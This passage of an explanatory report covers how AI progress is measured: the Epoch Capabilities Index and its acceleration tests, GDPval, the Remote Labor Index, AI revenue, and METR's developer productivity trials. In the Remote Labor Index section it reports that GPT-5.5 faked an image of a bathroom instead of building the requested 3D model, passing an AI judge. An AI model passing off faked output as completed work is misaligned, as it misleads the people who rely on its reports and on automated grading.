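| Model Y | 82% (predicted) | 27% (measured) | 145 |

In reality, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by looking for the values that best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They did not give the computer the models' release dates or the amount of compute each developer used, so the method does not assume that newer models are better.

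In the current version, Epoch AI also gives each model a 90% uncertainty interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative.

### What a point means

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the expected scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty were raised by ten. They would also stay the same if every capability and difficulty were doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points on the scale by convention, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling of water, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, which set the difficulty of WinoGrande to zero, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

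A difference in points corresponds to a change in the odds of success on a given benchmark. Ten more points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI (e<sup>2.1</sup>) and by about 2 on WeirdML (e<sup>0.8</sup>). The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

One number also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall scores predicted. Even so, one number predicts benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained about 80% of the variation on average.

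The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which rarely resemble real jobs and which developers can train for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Leading scores and the trend

These scores come from Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026. Each score has a 90% interval, except those of the two models used as fixed points.

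| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

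The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The best score among models without this ability rose by about 6 points a year. A line fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026 reaches 166 in September 2026, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score. The line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model.

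Small differences between models mean little. New results change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which in turn changes the scores of older models. In Epoch AI's data from around the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

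- the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index made from the second version of WeirdML.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *y* is the measure, *t* is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are fitted constants.

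| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant rate |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a possible jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | very gradual acceleration |
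| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* above 1 | acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*) | infinite at the date *t*<sub>0</sub> |

The time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, so a single straight line already means that task length grows exponentially. An exponential curve on this scale would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

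A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted models released after those used to fit it. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and recorded the errors in predicting later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process through to the latest data. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

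The number of releases could distort such a test, since a company that splits one improvement into five small releases produces more data points. To check for this, the researchers prepared the data in four ways, one of which tracked the best available score day by day. The main conclusions held in all four, and also when the researchers removed single models or blocks of days to see whether a different curve would come out best.

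Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But on each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the results do not establish a single growth rate or curve shape. Epoch AI also chose this split after it knew that reasoning models had appeared, and testing on unseen data does not correct for this hindsight.

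WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not recently trained for. The result could also reflect a lack of data, because the index covers only about a year before reasoning models. Still, the result is a reason not to extend the finding of acceleration to all of AI. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning.

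### One-off jumps and explosions

Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. These changes could have happened without AI helping with the research. They could have caused a one-time jump in the capabilities of the best models and then improvement at a faster but constant rate, rather than the continually accelerating improvement of an intelligence explosion.

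The two cases look alike until enough later models have been scored. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more, giving yearly values of 0, 6, 12, 26 and 40. A quadratic curve fitted to these five values comes within 1.4 points of each, which is less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. But the curve forecasts gains of about 19 and 22 points in the next two years, while a straight line that continues the recent rate forecasts 14 in each.

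So far, the scores of reasoning models fit a straight line. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The second figure is imprecise, since Fable 5's interval allows anything from 11 to 19 points a year. The data show no sign of acceleration during this period, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis seems to contradict this explanation. It estimated that progress sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-mini. But that analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the other line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early 2024, so a jump in September 2024 could by itself produce an estimated break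 several months earlier.

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon the index would reveal a future acceleration. When they simulated model scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If there were a 10% chance that progress had really doubled in pace, and the method always detected a real doubling, a detection would raise that chance only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

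The simulation also leaves out the delay before a company's internal models get public scores. This delay affects both the index and METR's chart. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, discussed in the later section on METR's assessment of the company.

### Capability has no natural unit

ECI and time horizon rank the models below in the same order, but the spacing between models depends on the scale. The ECI of the best models rises along a straight line, which looks like steady improvement. Their time horizons grow exponentially, which makes each new model seem far ahead of the last.

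| Step | Gain in ECI | Gain in time horizon | Doublings of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.6 points | 0.9 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.2 points | 3.9 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 points | 7.1 hours | 1.3 |

The steps between models get smaller in ECI points but larger in hours of time horizon. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took less than three months. In hours, it was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but in points it was about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any quantity that keeps doubling will produce comparisons like this.

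The last column shows that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four ECI points at every step, which almost reconciles the two measures. Epoch AI gave a figure of roughly five points per doubling when it launched the index. At four to five points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every three and a half to four and a half months, close to the latest reports on METR's measurements.

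We can see why from the formulas. METR's curve, 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>), becomes the formula behind the ECI if we write *C* for the logarithm of the horizon *H*, *D* for the logarithm of the task length *t* and *α* for *b*. Publishing e<sup>*C*</sup> instead of *C* would turn the ECI into an exponentially growing index without changing any of its predictions about benchmarks.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. This assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. On such a curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as large a gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. A curve of another shape could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Temperature had the same problem until the theory of heat gave it a natural scale, and nobody has such a theory for capability.

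METR's hours don't avoid the problem, even though an hour is a real unit. The hours measure the task, so saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable requires a further assumption. A doctoral student might solve in an hour a problem that would take a school pupil months of study, but few people would conclude that the doctoral student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

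### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some findings stay true however we stretch or compress the scale, provided that better models still get higher numbers:

- One model is more capable than another, as far as these benchmarks can show.
- A model reached a given level on a given date.
- One developer is a certain number of months behind another. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first model to score at least that much was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, a little over four months earlier.
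- A model with a given score should get a certain percentage on a named benchmark.

Other common claims depend on the scale, such as that AI has become twice as capable, that one improvement was larger than another at a different level, or that progress is linear, exponential or gradually accelerating. A curve that bends slowly upwards on one scale can be straight on another, so a good fit for a hyperbola would not by itself show that an explosion had begun.

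A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale. Suppose the ECI rises by 6 points a year up to some date and by 14 points a year after it. Switching to another smooth scale would multiply the rates just before and just after that date by the same number, because the models are at nearly the same level, so the ratio of the rates would still be about 2.3. This is only approximately true of the real data, because the level jumped in 2024 and researchers estimate the rates over long periods, but the choice of scale is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

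A change in the benchmarks could explain more of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If new benchmarks mainly test the skills at which reasoning models excel, the scale gives those skills more weight, and progress in general capability appears to speed up just as those models arrive. The time horizon offers only limited independent support for an acceleration, because it also relies on tasks with checkable answers and its longer tasks come from a different collection than its shortest ones. WeirdML, where the test stayed the same, showed no acceleration. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need a broad set of tasks that had stayed fixed since before 2024 and was still too hard for the best models.

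## Capability valued as paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and AI revenue

Two tests from late 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use tasks that resemble paid work and give each one a price, whereas a point on the ECI has no obvious value to anyone outside AI research. Both tests compare a model's output with a professional's. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional on almost half of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI companies' revenue is a third way to value capability in money, based on what customers pay.

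### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with 14 years' experience on average then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task for audio technicians is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. Each task has a written request, a finished result by a professional, and often reference files. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. The researchers priced each task by multiplying its estimated time by the occupation's median hourly wage.

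Other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled results. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers its work to the professional's or calls a tie. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%, on a public subset of 220 tasks.

Two experts gave the same verdict on which result was better only 71% of the time. Presentation also affected the verdicts. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and formatting, together with some better tools, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's results sometimes included its name.

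### GDPval scores in 2026

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a 74% win rate on GDPval by February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's later launch tables don't include this win rate. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used a different version of the test, GDPval-AA, and the tables in *GPT-6 Astra* leave GDPval out.

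GDPval-AA, from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses the 220 public tasks but compares models with one another and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

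These ratings do not show how often a model beats a professional. The current scale sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. The previous version put human experts' work at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, GPT-5.5's rating of 1494 in that version implies that it beats the expert 94% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 962 implies 45%. OpenAI's figures show the two models winning or tying 85% and 67% of the time, a much narrower gap.

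A more capable model can also get a lower rating. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better on most other tests. Astra averaged 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each document.

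### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from completed freelance projects. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the hours and price the freelancer reported. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less.

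The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data visualisations. The researchers excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and anything graders could not inspect in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

Three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The AI succeeds only if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds. When the benchmark launched, the AI agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the AI results and missing parts in 36%, and some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

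The graders agreed 94% of the time, but two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

### The rise to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026) reported the top score as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* when the results appeared in July. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models.

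A rate of 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects, and 2.5% is six. Allowing only for sampling error, the 95% intervals are roughly 12–21% and 1–5%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it comes from better test conditions, however. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Better conditions are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software.

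Human grading is still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it can track relative progress, but it greatly overestimated how much work AI can do.

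### Why the two tests disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | professionals wrote them for the test | freelancers had sold them to clients |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Graders decide | which result is better | whether a client would accept the AI's result |
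| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GDPval and RLI results disagree even for the same model, GPT-5.5. One cause is that RLI projects are larger. A GDPval task usually requires a single, fully specified document, while an RLI project may need a 3D model, five animations and consistent details across all of them, and every part has to be good enough. If a project had ten parts and a model got each one right 80% of the time independently, it would complete 11% of projects.

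Grading differences add to the gap between GDPval and RLI results. A GDPval grader can prefer an AI's report that contains a mistake if the professional's is worse overall, but an RLI grader will reject a project with a corrupted file or a missing video, however good the rest is.

The kind of work probably explains more of the RLI's low scores than the longer time its projects take people. The Center for AI Safety found that, unlike in METR's tests, success rates on the RLI were flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Models are weak at checking images, sound and 3D objects, which make up much of the RLI and little of GDPval.

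Even a perfect score on both tests would not show that AI could replace the people who do these jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that a model gets one complete set of instructions and never has to ask what the client wants, respond to feedback or follow company policy. They expect models that score highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

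### From success rates to saved hours

Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who tries the model first and does the task personally if the result is unsatisfactory. With a single attempt, the expected time is

checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task unaided.

Suppose a worker tries the model first, spends one hour checking its output, and does the whole task without it if the output fails. For a seven-hour task and a 50% success rate, the expected time is 4.5 hours, which makes the worker about 1.6 times as fast. At an 85% success rate, the expected time is about two hours, which makes the worker 3.4 times as fast. For a 29-hour project with a 2.5% success rate, trying the model first would take slightly longer than not using it. At 15.8%, it would save about 12% of the time.

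The attempt saves time only if the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the unaided time, which is 1/29, or 3.4%, for the long project. A model can therefore improve for years without being worth using for a kind of work, then become useful quite suddenly. The calculation unrealistically assumes that checking catches every fault and that failed attempts are worthless.

### Price-weighted automation rates

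The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. A price-weighted rate divides the total price of the projects the AI completed by the total price of all projects. Suppose a test has eight projects at $200, one at $1,400 and one at $7,000, for a total of $10,000.

| Projects the AI completes | Automation rate | Price-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three at $200 | 30% | 6% |
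| Three at $200 and the one at $1,400 | 40% | 20% |
| Only the one at $7,000 | 10% | 70% |

At the RLI's launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so its price-weighted rate was 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number of projects, but Claude's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. The price-weighted rate is less stable than the ordinary rate, because completing one $10,000 project adds about 7 percentage points to the first and 0.4 to the second.

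Mazeika and colleagues also calculate autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if a buyer uses AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost. If an AI completes three of the $200 projects above for $50 each, the buyer saves $450, or 4.5%. But this assumes the buyer knows beforehand which projects the AI will complete. Trying the AI on all ten would cost $500 and replace $600 of human work, so the buyer would save $100, or 1%, before paying anyone to check the results.

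### Why the rate is not a share of GDP

GDPval's tasks sample only the self-contained, digital part of each job, so multiplying GPT-5.5's 84.9% by the $3 trillion that workers in those occupations earn does not show that AI can do $2.5 trillion of work a year. The tasks leave out conversations with colleagues, confidential data and knowledge that nobody has written down. Thirty tasks also cannot represent everything an accountant or a nurse manager does, and the score doesn't weight them by how often they come up. Extrapolating from the RLI to an entire economy is an even larger step, because the index covers only $144,000 of selected freelance projects.

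Even with a better sample, a price-weighted rate would not measure AI's effect on GDP, because it uses the prices people charged before AI could do the work. GDP counts what buyers pay for final goods and services. If AI does a $200 job for $10 and demand does not change, spending on that job falls by 95%. The customer is better off, and the freelancer may do something else that adds to GDP. But the lower price may instead attract enough new customers to raise total spending. A price-weighted rate does not show which of these happens. The section on national productivity statistics covers estimates of AI's contribution to GDP.

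The mix of work is also changing, and a fixed set of old projects leaves out the new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

### Revenue as the market's answer

Measuring AI progress by revenue requires no graders or samples, because customers decide for themselves whether an AI product is worth its price. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game. Todd's revenue figures for the leading AI companies exclude Google's Gemini and run to the first months of 2026.

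| Period | Revenue growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2× | 7.2 months |
| 2025 | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| Early 2026, annualised | 8× | 4 months |

The doubling time of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue keeps getting shorter. Anthropic's growing share of the total is a simpler explanation for this than an intelligence explosion, which would have the same effect. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so as Anthropic's share increases, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold, even if neither company speeds up.

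Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. On a logarithmic chart, the line for their combined revenue curves upwards even though each company's line is straight. Todd therefore suggests watching whether Anthropic keeps growing tenfold once it has most of the revenue and can no longer gain much by taking customers from OpenAI.

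Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold, which was faster than its own trend. Todd doubts that such growth can last, because there are not enough chips to serve the demand. One quarter's growth can also come from a single successful product, so it is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

### What revenue misses

Revenue leaves out the value users get beyond what they pay. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 gains $80 that appears in no company's accounts. Economists call this gain consumer surplus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates it at $172 billion a year for generative AI in the United States by early 2026. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody observes the highest price a user would have paid.

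Price cuts can make revenue fall while AI does the same work. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol read and $30 per million that it wrote. By September, the prices were $4 and $20. A customer who used a million of each paid $24 instead of $35, so OpenAI earned 31% less for the same work. New models can also raise revenue. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times Sol's reduced prices, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost only about 60% more per task because it used fewer tokens.

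AI companies also earn nothing from the models they run for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Using AI for internal research is the use most relevant to an intelligence explosion, and it may reduce revenue because it takes up chips that could serve customers.

### What inflates revenue

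AI companies can raise their revenue by selling below cost and covering the losses with investors' money. If a user on a $20 subscription uses computing that costs the company $50, the company reports $20 of revenue and loses $30. The customer may well cancel if the price rises to cover the cost. Rapid revenue growth at such prices shows that people want AI at a subsidized price, but not that it is worth what it costs to run.

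Circular deals can raise revenue without any outside demand. Suppose an AI company invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends $60 million of it on the AI company's models. The AI company can report $60 million in extra sales paid for with its own money. The start-up may still find the models useful, but its purchase isn't evidence that anyone else values them at that price.

Adding up the revenue of several companies can also count the same money twice. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool and its maker pays $70 of that to an AI company, the two firms together report $170 of revenue from one $100 purchase. GDP avoids this by subtracting what each firm buys from other firms.

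### What these measures would show in an explosion

GDPval's win rate has little room left to rise, so it could not show an acceleration among the best models. The RLI has plenty of room, but it contains design, media and data work rather than AI research. A jump in the RLI score from 16% to 60% within a few months would be strong evidence that AI could automate much more remote work, which is relevant to rapid economic expansion. AI research could accelerate well before that if models improved at programming and running experiments while still failing at animation.

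Revenue would rise only after a company had released its better models and found enough chips to run them. The price of renting chips might rise sooner, because companies would bid for more computing as each chip did more valuable work. Todd reports that this price rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% annually. A popular new coding product could cause the same rise, and Todd leaves open whether the increase was temporary. If an explosion were under way, the price should keep rising even as chip production grew, unless new algorithms reduced the computing needed for each task faster than demand increased.

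## Productivity experiments with programmers

AI revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but not how much more work they finish with it. The most direct way to find out is to compare people's work with and without AI. Researchers have done this mostly with programmers, who adopted AI early and whose tools record every change they make. The results range from a 19% slowdown to almost three times as much coding activity, partly because the studies measure different things.

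### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. In a randomised trial, chance decides who or what gets a treatment, so other differences tend to cancel out. The participants were 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

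Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including the time they spent on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

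Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one task into two. The researchers estimated

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the estimate corrects for this.

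The developers thought AI made them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their average prediction was equivalent to 76 minutes with it. After the trial, their average estimate was equivalent to 80 minutes, but the measured result was equivalent to 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI. They did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

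### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left AI little to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
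- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- AI lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions, checking output and waiting for the AI. The waiting took only about 4% of their time.

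The evidence was unclear for ten other causes and pointed against the remaining six, such as unfamiliarity with the editor. The researchers caution that they had too little data to test each cause separately. Several of the five likely causes apply mainly to experts working on mature projects, so the trial is weak evidence about beginners or new programs. The trial is also out of date as a measure of AI, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, while the leading models of late 2026 can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The gap between believed and measured speed still matters because many later productivity figures rely on what people believe.

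### Code that passes tests but needs repair

METR also gave 18 tasks from the trial's projects to an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked alone. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent's code passed all of the project developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, four of which had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time that tasks of this kind had taken the original developers.

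A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency in their judgement, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that their projects had adopted.

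The study shows that code that passes the tests often still needs work from someone else. A productivity measure should count this work, which benchmark scores omit. The study does not establish a limit on what agents can do, because its newest model dates from September 2025 and each agent had only one attempt. A human programmer would usually get comments and revise the code, and an agent might also fix many of the faults if someone pointed them out.

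### The 2026 update and the refusal to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
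| 10 of the same developers | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers were increasingly unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

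Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but reduces the other four to half an hour each. AI therefore cuts the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial will show no effect. Randomisation can't correct this, because tasks are randomly assigned only after the developer has chosen which ones to submit.

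The first trial probably had some of this bias too. A participant's account, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made more developers decline to take part. One developer who took part completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

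Working time had also become harder to define. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and checking the result, the task could count as either ten minutes or an hour of work.

METR considered several other designs. It could pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive experiments. It could choose the tasks itself, but the work would be less realistic. It could also randomly assign each developer to do all their tasks with AI or all of them without it. Developers could then no longer avoid the restriction by holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. On 5 December 2026, METR's front page still featured the 2025 trial and no newer randomised trial with developers. The best evidence on the models of 2026 comes from studies of programmers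 who chose whether to use AI.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging it makes the changes part of the program. The company did not limit the use of its AI coding tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

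The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They then divided this change by the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if AI users' output rises by 60% while these colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.45.

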